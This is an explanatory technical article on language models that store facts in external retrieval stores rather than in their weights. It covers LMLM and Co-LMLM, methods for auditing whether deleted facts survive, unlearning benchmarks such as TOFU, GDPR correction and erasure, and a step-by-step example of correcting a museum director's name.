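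Limited storage space is another reason to move facts out of the weights. *KARLA* (2026) cites earlier estimates that a language model can hold about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 360 million parameters could hold about 90 megabytes of facts.

### What pretraining with retrieval leaves behind

In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) tested whether a model stores fewer facts if it can look at relevant text throughout its training. They trained models to fill in blanks in about 400 million words of popular Wikipedia articles. Some of the models also received a paraphrase of the complete passage, which stood in for a perfect search result. If the blank hid a person's name, for example, the paraphrase would contain it.

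The researchers then removed the retrieval part and tested what remained. Models performed badly without a replacement because they relied on input from that part, so the researchers replaced it with a simple linear layer and trained only that layer. The table gives results for the largest models, with 98 million parameters. The two rows on facts give a score out of 100 for how high the right answer ranked. LAMBADA measures whether a model can follow a long passage.

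| Test, with retrieval off | Trained without retrieval | Trained with half the paraphrases replaced by random text | Trained with correct paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from T-REx | 53.6 | 49.1 | 41.5 |
| Facts from SQuAD | 32.1 | 23.2 | 15.8 |
| LAMBADA | 46.0 | 43.2 | 37.5 |

Models kept fewer facts the more they could rely on the paraphrases. This steady pattern is good evidence that retrieval caused the difference. The models with retrieval also did slightly better on most tests of grammar, but worse on understanding long passages. Samuel and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to get the wider context from the paraphrase instead of working it out themselves.

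On T-REx, though, the model trained with correct paraphrases scored 77% as high as the ordinary one. The paraphrases helped it fill in the blank, but training still rewarded it for writing "Lind" there, so its weights could learn the name.

### Leaving looked-up values out of the loss

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, removed that reward. Their design is now known as a limited memory language model, or LMLM. They start by marking facts in the training text as database lookups. A marked sentence about the museum would look like this:

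> The director of the Halden Museum is [look up: Halden Museum, director → Reyes] Reyes.

The model trains on this text in the usual way, except that the loss skips the value that the database returns:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t\notin V}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $V$ contains the positions of the returned values and of the marker that closes each lookup. The model still learns to write the query and the second "Reyes", which it can copy from the value just before it. After training, when the model writes a query, software searches the database and inserts the result.

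Because marking billions of words by hand would be impractical, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark a small set of passages, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those examples to mark the rest. GPT-4o could see each whole passage, so some of its queries depended on later words that a model writing from left to right wouldn't have yet. To help filter these out, a second model flagged the queries it predicted least well.

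The result was a database of 54.6 million triples, each with an entity, a relation and a value. An auditor can read both the triples and the queries that the model writes. Correcting the triples is harder, because the database has 8.5 million different names for relations, nearly as many as it has entities. If an editor corrects the Halden's "director", an entry under "head of museum" may still list Lind. The system matches queries by similarity, so a differently worded query could retrieve the old entry.

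A 382-million-parameter LMLM with access to the database wrote more accurate biographies than an ordinary model of the same size. A reference source supported 31.9% of the LMLM's claims, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B.

### How Co-LMLM retrieves a fact

A written query with an entity and a relation suits simple facts, but much of what a text states doesn't fit that form. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written query with a vector and the triple with a piece of ordinary text. Its model, Co-LMLM, looks up a fact in three steps.

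1. The model writes a special FACT token at the point where it needs a fact.
2. The system takes the model's last-layer vector at that token as the query and finds the entry with the closest key.
3. It copies the entry's text, such as "Reyes", into the context, adds a closing marker, and lets the model continue.

If no key is similar enough, the model continues the text using its weights. An auditor therefore has to check the log for failed lookups as well as successful ones.

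After training, the researchers run the model over the marked text and save its vector at each FACT token as a key, together with the words that state the fact. Each entry also links to its source document. The kNN-LM builds its store in a similar way, but saves an entry for every word and blends probabilities instead of inserting text.

Training combines two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$$

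The next-token loss skips the set $M$, which contains the words of each fact and its closing marker:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}=-\sum_{t\notin M}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The opening FACT token stays in the loss, because the model has to learn when to look something up.

The contrastive loss teaches the model to produce useful queries. Each marked fact comes with a question, such as "Who is the director of the Halden Museum?" The model computes a vector $f_i$ at the FACT token in the document and a vector $q_i$ at the end of the question. For a batch of $B$ such pairs,

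$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{f_i\cdot q_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{f_i\cdot q_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{q_i\cdot f_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{q_i\cdot f_k/\tau}}\right]$$

The loss is low when each fact's vector is closer to its own question's vector than to those of other questions, and each question's vector is closer to its own fact's vector than to those of other facts. The constant $\tau$ is 0.07, which magnifies small differences between dot products. Suppose the vector for the Halden's director has a dot product of 0.8 with its own question and 0.6 with a question about the museum's founder. If these are the only two questions, the right one gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.2/0.07})\approx0.95$. Two documents that name the director should end up with similar vectors, because both have to match nearly the same question.

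### Results with the store switched on

Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters. A store built from Wikipedia had about 240 million entries, and a larger one that added educational web pages had about 2.2 billion. They tested text prediction with the larger store, which helped considerably on web pages. The question-answering results below come from the Wikipedia store.

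On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 deliberately difficult factual questions, the 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM answered 21.2% correctly. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 0.3%, and an improved version of the earlier LMLM scored 5.6%. Co-LMLM's score is close to GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the public leaderboard, but Co-LMLM has a large advantage because it looks facts up, and the benchmark is meant to measure recall from a model's weights.

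An ordinary model with ordinary retrieval is a fairer comparison. The next table compares 360-million-parameter models that also trained on web text. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, the PopQA questions used here cover only obscure subjects, and T-REx consists of factual statements for the model to complete.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with four retrieved passages | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 86.4% |
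| Co-LMLM | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM with four retrieved passages | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% | 86.5% |

Co-LMLM did better on obscure subjects and hard questions, and ordinary retrieval did better on the other two tests. Using both worked best.

The change to vector queries makes auditing harder, because auditors can see in the log what the store returned but can't read the query as text. Feldman and colleagues also trained a version that writes its query as a question. That version would be easier to audit, but it scored only 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified and took about 13 times as long to form each query.

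### The test with the store switched off

The case for treating these models as auditable depends on how little factual knowledge their weights hold. To test this, Feldman and colleagues stopped Co-LMLM from writing the FACT token, so that it had to answer from its weights. The 360-million-parameter model's PopQA score fell from 46.5% to 13.5%. They take drops like this as evidence that training moved factual knowledge from the weights to the store.

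The drop shows that most of the right answers depended on the store, but not that the weights hold fewer facts than usual, because the ordinary model scored only 16.2%. The last column of this table divides the score with the store off by the ordinary model's score.

| Model and test | Ordinary model | Store on | Store off | Store off as a share of ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-LMLM, PopQA | 16.2% | 46.5% | 13.5% | 83% |
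| Co-LMLM, TriviaQA | 7.5% | 31.4% | 6.0% | 80% |
| Co-LMLM, T-REx | 46.3% | 47.4% | 27.4% | 59% |
| Co-LMLM with web text, PopQA | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% | 92% |
| Co-LMLM with web text, TriviaQA | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% | 49% |
| Co-LMLM with web text, T-REx | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% | 66% |
| LMLM (382 million parameters), T-REx | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% | 74% |

PopQA is a poor test of this question because its subjects each get fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month, and a small ordinary model hardly learns such facts. The 2.7-point difference is also not much larger than the ordinary model's 1.9-point margin of error. At 135 million parameters the two models score about the same, 15.4% for Co-LMLM without its store and 15.2% for the ordinary model.

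TriviaQA has a similar problem when the models train only on Wikipedia, since the ordinary model gets only 7.5% right. After training on web text, the ordinary model answers more questions correctly, and Co-LMLM without its store scores about half as well. T-REx gives the most consistent evidence, with gaps of 16 to 19 points for Co-LMLM at both sizes and on both kinds of training text. So the weights probably do hold fewer of the facts that an ordinary small model can learn, though they are far from empty.

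Even the T-REx gap may partly reflect the way the test works. The model has learned to write a FACT token just before a fact, and the test blocks that token at this point, so some wrong answers may come from the disruption rather than from missing knowledge. Samuel and colleagues avoided this problem by training a replacement layer. The model may also guess some answers correctly. In one T-REx item, it has to supply the word after "is an Indian", and the answer is "actor".

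The biography test gave the opposite result. With the store off, a reference source supported 18.7% of the claims made by the 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM, compared with 10.0% for the ordinary model. Co-LMLM may have learned to make safer claims, or its weights may hold more biographical facts than the other tests suggest.

Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence that the masking works. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors and tracked how well the models predicted the masked values. An ordinary model soon learned the values, while the LMLM's loss on them stayed high. But they acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights of their pretrained models.

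### How facts still reach the weights

Co-LMLM keeps some facts in its weights by design. The model that annotates its training text is instructed to leave common knowledge, such as the capital of France, unmarked. An operator can't count on correcting such a fact through the store, because Co-LMLM may never look it up.

Other facts go unmarked by mistake. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check the markings on the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles and found that the annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. That rate is low for a single mention, but well-known facts appear many times. If misses were independent, a fact stated in 27 documents would have about an even chance of appearing unmarked at least once, and one stated in 100 documents would have a 93% chance. One unmarked mention may be too little for a small model to learn from. But models learn frequently repeated facts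 most easily, so those facts are also the most likely to end up both in the general weights and outside them.

Feldman and colleagues say that training questions can also leak facts into the weights. About 8% of the marking errors were questions that gave away their own answer or something stated later in the document.

### Separate memories that no one can read

Other designs also separate a memory from the rest of the network, but store it as numbers learned during training. A memory layer, for example, adds a very large table of keys and values and uses only the few entries that best match the current text. Feldman and colleagues note that such memories can make a model more accurate, but that people can't inspect or edit them directly.

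*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, DeepSeek's conditional memory module. According to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), Engram uses a fixed formula to convert each run of two or three tokens into row numbers in a table, then adds the vectors from those rows to the model's computation. In the largest version, the table accounts for 18.5 billion of 39.5 billion parameters.

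An engineer could therefore work out which rows the phrase "Halden Museum" uses. But the vectors in those rows may reflect anything that helped the model predict text around that phrase, such as the museum's city or opening hours. Other phrases can share the same rows. Erasing the rows could damage what the model learned about these other facts and phrases, and Lind's name might survive in the general weights, which were trained on the same sentences.

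*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) divides a model's memory into four levels of increasingly specialized blocks. For each text, the model fetches only a small part of each level. The deepest blocks are active $16^4=65{,}536$ times less often than the general weights, and the texts that update them resemble each other. This protects rare facts from being overwritten. But a block that holds the name of the Halden's director probably also holds many facts about similar subjects, so deleting the block to remove the name would probably remove those facts too.

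Parametric RAG is the method of training a small set of weight changes, called an adapter, for each document. In the version that Tang, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examine most closely, a language model first rewrites the document $d_i$ and writes three questions and answers about it. Training on this material produces the adapter $\Delta\theta_i$. For a question $q$, the system adds the adapters of the $k$ retrieved documents to the weights:

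$$y=\arg\max_y P\Big(y\mid q;\ \theta+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta\theta_i\Big)$$

The adapters lose much of the detail. Tang and colleagues tested them on 600 questions about news from 2025 that the models couldn't have learned in training, and supplied the right passages each time. Qwen2.5 7B answered 15.8% correctly with no help, 20.3% with the adapters, 69.8% with the text in its context, and 77.2% with both. In the two smaller models tested, a faster variant that generates adapters with a second network, instead of training each one, did no better than having no document. Its adapters were nearly identical regardless of the document's content.

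An operator can withdraw a whole document by deleting its adapter. To correct one sentence, they have to edit the text and train the adapter again.

| Design | Can a person read one fact? | Can they trace it? | Can they delete it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM | Yes, as a triple | To a document, if the operator records the source | Yes, from the store |
| Co-LMLM | Yes, with the source document for context | To a document | Yes, from the store, one entry per mention |
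| Memory layers | No | No | No |
| Conditional memory | No | To a phrase at most | No |
| Hierarchical memories | No | To a group of similar texts at most | No |
| Parametric RAG | Only in the original document | To a document | Only by retraining the adapter |

The entries for LMLM and Co-LMLM apply only to their stores. Both teams report that their models forget facts when someone deletes them from the store, but any copy in the weights would need a separate check.

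Some designs fall between these groups. KBLaM, as *KARLA* describes it, turns a knowledge base into vectors that an operator can update without retraining. But the model has to process all of them for every question, which limits it to small collections. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) does the opposite of Co-LMLM by moving separate entries into weights. It trains an extra network beside a frozen model to replace a kNN store.

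### What it costs to keep facts outside

The training text needs marking before pretraining. For Co-LMLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 60,000 documents, and two smaller models trained on these marked the rest, including 90 billion tokens of web text. Feldman and colleagues call the cost relatively modest. About a quarter of the finished annotations contained some error, though many were minor, such as a span that was slightly too wide.

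The store is also much larger than the model. Compressed to 96 bytes each, the keys for its 2.2 billion entries take up about 210 gigabytes, not counting the text, while the weights of the 360-million-parameter model take up less than one gigabyte. Because the model's weights produced the keys, its queries may no longer match them if an engineer fine-tunes it. Feldman and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to adapt the store.

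Feldman and colleagues examined 45 wrong answers to PopQA questions. In 32, the model searched at the right point but retrieved the wrong entry. When asked who wrote *Rage*, for example, it retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a different book with that title. In 12, it never looked up the fact. It retrieved the right answer but failed to use it in only one case. This gives some reason to expect that the model would use a corrected entry once it retrieved it, although the store in this test hadn't been edited to contradict the training text.

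Forcing a lookup before every answer raised the score on SimpleQA Verified from 21.7% to 27.6%. On PopQA, it corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong.

All of these experiments used models much smaller than current commercial ones. The largest LMLM pretrained from scratch had 382 million parameters. Bigger models learn more from rare mentions, so the few facts that the annotators miss could matter more at larger scales. Zhao and colleagues taught an existing 1-billion-parameter Llama model to use lookups through extra training, but masking values at that stage can't remove what the model learned in its original pretraining.

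## Removing a fact from a system that has two memories

Some corrections require removing the old fact. Suppose the museum's editor deletes the entry that names Lind as the current director. The system can still answer "Lind" for any of three reasons.

The model may have the name in its weights, from old news stories. The store may hold an equivalent entry that the editor missed, such as "Head of the Halden: Lind". Or the system may reconstruct the fact from related entries. If Lind's name is on this year's loan agreements, and the museum's rules require the director to sign them, a capable model can infer that Lind is the director.

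An editor needs to know whether the answer came from the weights or from a missed entry in the retrieval store, because correcting one leaves the other unchanged. Querying the full system once doesn't reveal which source it used.

### The same question under three conditions

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separate the routes by asking the same model the same question three times:

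1. with the store intact and retrieval on
2. with the fact deleted and retrieval on
3. with the fact deleted and retrieval off

The intact run shows whether the system could answer the question in the first place. The other two provide the measurements. For a fact $f$ with the answer $o$, let $Y_{\text{on}}(f)$ and $Y_{\text{off}}(f)$ be the model's answers after the deletion, with retrieval on and off. Parametric leakage is

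$$L(f)=\mathbb{1}[Y_{\text{off}}(f)=o]$$

which is 1 if the model still gives the deleted answer with retrieval off, and 0 otherwise. Retrieval-mediated correctness is

$$R(f)=\mathbb{1}[Y_{\text{on}}(f)=o\ \text{ and }\ Y_{\text{off}}(f)\neq o]$$

which is 1 if the model gives the deleted answer only when it can search. Averaging each over all the deleted facts gives a rate.

Suppose an auditor deletes 1,000 facts. The model still gets 40 right with retrieval off and 120 right with it on, and 30 facts are in both groups.

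| | Right with retrieval off | Wrong with retrieval off |
|---|---|---|
| Right with retrieval on | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong with retrieval on | 10 | 870 |

$L$ is 40/1,000, or 4%, and $R$ is 90/1,000, or 9%. An auditor who tested only the full system would report that 12% of the facts had survived. That figure doesn't separate facts that survived in the weights from those that survived in the store. It also misses ten facts that are still in the weights, because the system gets them wrong when a search returns something misleading. Those ten could reappear whenever a search fails.

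The weights, the store or both may have supplied the 30 facts in the top left cell. $L$ counts all of them and $R$ counts none. This matters little when leakage is low. But if a model's weights contain 900 of the 1,000 facts, $R$ can't exceed 10%, even if the store still contains a copy of every one.

### What survived deletion

Raeesi and Roed audited the 382-million-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues trained to look up facts. They used the model's released database and 12 small stores of their own, with four versions each for countries, politicians and sports. To delete a fact, they removed its entry and every entry that their list of alternative names marked as equivalent.

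They tested 2,038 facts in six wordings each, for 12,228 comparisons. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in about 14 of them (0.11%). The table shows what survived in each kind of store. Its last column divides the rate after deletion by the rate before.

| Store | Contents | Right when intact | Right after deletion ($L+R$) | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released database | 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia | 46% | 0.7% | 2% |
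| Base | Each fact once, under its usual name | 33% | 3.7% | 11% |
| Alias | Each fact only under alternative names | 33% | 6.2% | 19% |
| Collision | Base, plus similar entries with different answers | 46% | 7.2% | 16% |
| Noise | Base, plus other entries with the same answer | 33% | 13.6% | 41% |

The intact system got most questions wrong, so the rates after deletion make deletion look more effective than it was. The average of 13.6% in the noise stores is about two fifths of the rate before deletion. Results also varied widely between these stores. The one about politicians scored almost zero when intact, so deletion could hardly lower its score. In the one about countries, a score for word overlap on direct questions fell only from 63% to 47%.

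Retrieval clearly caused most of the surviving answers. In the noise stores, 418 answers were right only with retrieval on. In each of the four versions, at most 4 were right only with retrieval off.

One of the deleted facts was that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C. The noise store also had an entry giving Washington, D.C. as the "seat of government" of the "Government of United States". Most people would call this the same fact, but the list of equivalents didn't include it. The system retrieved the entry and gave the deleted answer. The noise figure therefore mainly measures missed equivalents. The study didn't test whether a model can reconstruct a fact by combining several entries, and the audited system retrieves only the closest one.

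The retrieval settings may also have raised the residue. If no entry was similar enough to the query, the audited system returned the closest one anyway. The design Zhao and colleagues describe returns "unknown" instead.

Raeesi and Roed also report the retrieval artifact rate, which counts right answers given when no retrieved entry was equivalent to the deleted fact. It matched $R$ almost exactly in every kind of store. The match follows from the definitions, as they partly acknowledge, so it isn't independent confirmation. If the deletion removes every entry on the list of equivalents, none can be retrieved, so every right answer counts as an artifact. The match confirms that the deletion worked as intended, but not that the list was complete.

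One suggestion is to delete every entry whose vector is close to that of the deleted fact, and another is to store different wordings as links to a single record. Deleting by similarity could remove too much, since entries about the Halden's director and its founder may have very similar vectors. A single record would be safer, though someone would still have to recognise that two wordings state the same fact.

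### Why the leakage figure may be too low

With retrieval off, every lookup returned the word "unknown". The model had learned to copy whatever a lookup returned, and the software also raised the probability of starting a lookup. A wrong answer may therefore show only that the model copied "unknown" as it was trained to, whether or not its weights held the fact.

The results for the countries stores suggest that this happened. With retrieval off, the model gave no right answers in the collision version in any of the six wordings, not even for the capital of the United States. It would be surprising if a model that had gone through Wikipedia eight times had no trace of that fact.

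Zhao and colleagues' own test supports the same conclusion, because the same model scored 38.5% on T-REx without its database. That test used different facts and accepted the answer anywhere in the first five words, but the gap is too large to treat 0.11% as a measure of what the weights hold. A stricter audit would stop the model from starting any lookups, then sample many answers and try prompts that end just before the fact.

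Raeesi and Roed tested one small model, and the stores they built held only 100 to 240 facts each. They didn't test ordinary retrieval-augmented systems, whose models learn facts in training without any masking. The three conditions would work on those systems too, but leakage would probably be far higher. An auditor would then also need the replacement test to find out whether the store still affects the answer.

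### Measuring unlearning in the weights

When a fact remains in the weights, the operator may want the model to unlearn it. Unlike a knowledge edit, unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The reliable way to unlearn is to retrain the model without the data, but this takes far too much compute to repeat for each removal request.

Approximate methods adjust a trained model's weights instead. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, making the model less likely to produce it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model away from unwanted answers in a more controlled way.

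*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of unlearning. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned models on all of them. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. It is also practical to train a comparison model that never saw the authors to be forgotten. Questions about the other invented authors, real authors and world facts test whether the unlearning damaged anything else.

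The main measurement is the truth ratio. For a question $q$, it compares a set $A$ of wrong answers $\hat a$ with a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right one:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents adjust for length. Suppose the question is what an author's father did for a living. If the right answer gets an adjusted probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones average 0.1, the ratio is 0.25, so the model favours the right answer. A model with no information about the author would usually have a ratio closer to 1. A ratio of 10 would be suspicious too, because a lack of information would not make the right answer so much less likely than the wrong ones.

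Forget quality, as *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) defines it, is the $p$-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on these ratios. The test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for the unlearned model and the comparison model:

$$D=\sup_r\left|F_{\text{unlearned}}(r)-F_{\text{comparison}}(r)\right|$$

A low $p$-value means that a gap this large would be unlikely if the two models behaved alike. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as successful forgetting, but it shows only that the test found no clear difference. Forgetting two authors involves 40 questions, so by the usual approximation the gap can reach about 0.30 before the $p$-value falls below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 0.10, so the smaller task is easier to pass.

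None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried was effective. They found it hard to remove what the model knew about the chosen authors without harming what it knew about the others.

### When the score improves and the answers remain

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget two TOFU authors. Forget quality, reported as the base-10 logarithm of the $p$-value, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 is the best possible score. Yet when the researchers asked about the occupations of one author's parents, the model repeated word for word the original answer that they were a florist and a game developer.

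The truth ratio did not detect that the unlearned model still gave the original sentences a high probability, because the ratio uses a paraphrase of the right answer. The model gave the paraphrases about the same probability as the comparison model did. When Cho and colleagues scored the original sentences instead, forget quality fell from −5.03 to −31.05. Even −5.03 is far below the usual pass mark of about −1.3 on this scale, so the model had not passed, but the example shows that a better score can be misleading.

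Their alternative, FADE, has no fixed answers. It samples 100 answers to each question from both models and compares the probabilities that the two models give them:

$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_c}\left[\log\frac{p_c(x)}{p_u(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_c(x)}\right]$$

Here $p_c$ is the comparison model and $p_u$ is the unlearned model, and identical models score zero. By this measure, many unlearning methods left the model further from the comparison model than it was before unlearning. A model can score high because it produces damaged text or because it remembers too much, so a high score doesn't prove that the model still retains the facts.

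FADE and forget quality both need a comparison model that trained without the unwanted data. The museum's operator won't have one.

### Suppressed facts can return

A model that no longer gives an answer may still hold the fact. Cho and colleagues list experiments in which other researchers recovered facts that a model had supposedly unlearned. Some used carefully written prompts, and others fine-tuned the model on related or even unrelated text. In one case, quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory) was enough. Operators routinely quantize models, so a fact could return without anyone trying to recover it.

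In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tested whether fine-tuning could restore unlearned text. They used NPO to make a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on part of the text and measured how well it predicted the rest. Ten steps of fine-tuning reversed the unlearning. A model never trained on the books learned much more slowly, so the unlearned model must have retained something that helped it relearn them.

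An auditor with access to a model's weights can use this as a test. After unlearning, the auditor trains the model briefly on some of the removed material and checks whether the rest comes back faster than it should. The auditor again needs a baseline for comparison, either a model that never saw the material or at least similar material that the audited model never saw.

### Weights built for removal

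Ghosal and colleagues argue that removal should be part of a model's design. Their models, called NULLs, have two kinds of neurons in each feed-forward layer. Every document uses the shared "backbone" neurons. Each source, such as one Wikipedia article, also uses its own selection from a pool of "sink" neurons. If $h$ is the layer's vector of activations and $m_s$ is a mask of ones and zeros for source $s$, the layer uses

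$$\tilde h=h\odot m_s$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching numbers. The main model had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sink neurons per layer, of which each article used 100. A random-number generator picks those 100 from the article's title, so the model needs no stored list.

This arrangement separates facts without anyone labelling them. Of about 6 million articles, each sink neuron is active for about 75,000, while each backbone neuron is active for all of them. A fact from one article therefore meets much less interference in the sinks, and the model learns it there first. Once the sinks predict the fact, storing it in the backbone too would do little to reduce the training loss. Facts that appear in many articles do accumulate in the backbone.

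To unlearn an article, the operator stops using its mask. In their tests, Ghosal and colleagues switched to the mask of the most similar remaining article and compared the result with a model retrained without the original. They sorted facts into three groups:

- Unique facts, which the retrained model no longer got right, mostly disappeared.
- Inferred facts, which appeared in only one article but which the retrained model could still work out, remained.
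- Shared facts, which appeared in several articles, remained.

NPO and gradient ascent, by contrast, damaged shared facts about as quickly as they removed those specific to the article. With the books' sinks turned off, the Harry Potter model resisted adversarial prompts and relearned the text no faster than a model that had never been trained on it. Given the opening words of the series, it produced text about a city council meeting. The Wikipedia model averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard model of the same size.

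Leakage is hard to interpret because a model can infer a deleted answer from other things it knows, which retraining wouldn't prevent. An auditor who finds 4% leakage should check how many of those facts a model without the source would also get right.

For the museum, a larger difficulty is that NULLs remove sources rather than facts. Hundreds of news stories named Lind as director, so her directorship would probably be stored as shared knowledge and remain in the model. The design better suits a private person who appears in one article. The operator also has to define the sources before training. Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested requests that don't follow the boundaries between those sources, models above 1 billion parameters, or the effects of further training.

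Switching off a mask also leaves the information in the model, so someone with the weights, the code and the article's title could switch the mask back on. The operator can instead permanently set the article's sink neurons to zero, but other articles share those neurons. Each deletion removes about 1.25% of every other article's sink neurons, so after 55 deletions about half of them would be gone. The experiments tested only reversible removal.

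### Deleting entries from Co-LMLM

Keeping facts in a store avoids this damage. Feldman and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU with Co-LMLM, the model that looks facts up with a vector. They added the invented biographies to its store, fine-tuned the model on the marked text, and deleted the entries for 5% of the authors. Forget quality was above 0.05, and the model did as well as before on everything it was meant to keep. The deletion didn't change the weights. When they applied NPO to an ordinary model of similar size, that model did worse on the facts it should have kept. Zhao and colleagues had reported much the same for the earlier design.

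TOFU is a favourable test for these models. Its invented authors are new to the model, and the fine-tuning masked the facts about them from the start, so the weights had little chance to learn those facts. A real person may appear in many pretraining documents, and the annotators may have missed the fact in some of them. The invented authors probably also have few duplicate entries under other names. Such duplicates caused most of the trouble in the noise stores.

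The scoring also differs, because Zhao and colleagues leave the looked-up values out when they calculate answer probabilities. They warn that the results aren't directly comparable with those of ordinary models. Forget quality depends on such probabilities. The result supports the claim that deleting a fact from the store removes it cleanly if the weights never learned it, but it doesn't show how many real facts the weights never learned.

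### Correction and erasure under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people separate rights to correction and erasure. Under Article 16, they can have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. Under Article 17, they can have personal data erased on certain grounds, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

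If the museum's assistant keeps naming Lind as director, the error concerns both Lind and Reyes, and either might ask for a correction. The museum can then update the store and make sure the system uses it, while keeping the true statement that Lind held the post until March.

Suppose an old staff note in the store records that Lind left because of illness, and she asks the museum to erase it. Marking the note as outdated wouldn't be enough, because the information itself has to go. The version history and retrieval logs that help an auditor would still contain the information, as would saved answers, backups and any notes an agent had written from the entry. The museum can keep a record of the deletion, but the record shouldn't mention the illness. Article 19 also requires an organisation to tell recipients of the data about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate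 effort.

The GDPR dates from 2016 and contains no specific rules for language models. Tests can show whether the assistant still reveals the illness, and whether it does so from its weights. But it is a legal question whether a fact counts as erased if ten steps of fine-tuning could bring it back. The museum may also be unable to change the weights itself, since it probably rents the model from a developer.

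Maini and colleagues expect most removal requests to come from people who appear in only a few training documents, and are more hopeful about removing facts about these people. A famous person's data would be much harder to remove, but the researchers consider this less pressing because the person is already a public figure.

### An order of checks for one correction

The museum's editor can combine these tests with those for the store. Starting with the store makes sense because changes there take minutes and an early change to the weights could hide an outdated entry. The results below are invented.

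1. Confirm the facts and write the questions. The editor checks that Reyes took over in March and that the city hasn't yet filled the seat on the arts board. They write 20 questions whose answer should now be Reyes, including rewordings and tasks such as addressing a loan request. They add others whose answers should stay the same, such as who held the post before Reyes.
2. Run the questions before changing anything, with retrieval on and off. The assistant names Lind in 18 of the 20 answers with retrieval on and 17 with it off. Without these figures, the editor couldn't tell a successful correction from a question the system never understood.
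3. Correct the store. The editor searches by word and by meaning for entries that name Lind, describe her or depend on her being director, and then clears the saved answers.
4. Ask again with retrieval on, several times each, in new conversations and in ones where the assistant has already said "Lind". It now names Reyes in 17 answers. The log shows that the assistant never searched in two of the other three cases. In the third, it retrieved the new staff page but still answered "Lind".
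5. In a test copy of the store, remove every entry that names Reyes as director and ask again. The assistant names Lind in all 20 answers. These could come from the weights or from an entry that the editor missed.
6. Turn retrieval off and ask again. The assistant names Lind in 17 answers, as before, so the weights still hold the old fact. The other three point to the store, and the log from step 5 leads to an old newsletter about "the Halden's chief, Lind". The editor corrects it and repeats steps 4 and 5.
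7. Check that the store controls the answer. In the test copy, the editor replaces both names with "Moe" in every entry about the current director. If the assistant answers "Moe", it is following the store. If it answers "Lind" or "Reyes" although it retrieved the altered entries, it is probably answering from its weights.
8. Decide whether the weights need to change. For this correction, requiring a search before any answer about staff would deal with the two missed searches at little cost. The editor would ask the developer for a change to the weights only if errors continued, or if the task were an erasure. In the case of an erasure, they should also ask for evidence that the fact doesn't return after further training or quantization.
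9. Keep the questions and run them again whenever the museum changes the model, the embedding model or the way it splits documents. A new version of the model may have learned Reyes's name, in which case the editor will need to repeat the "Moe" test to find out whether the store still matters.
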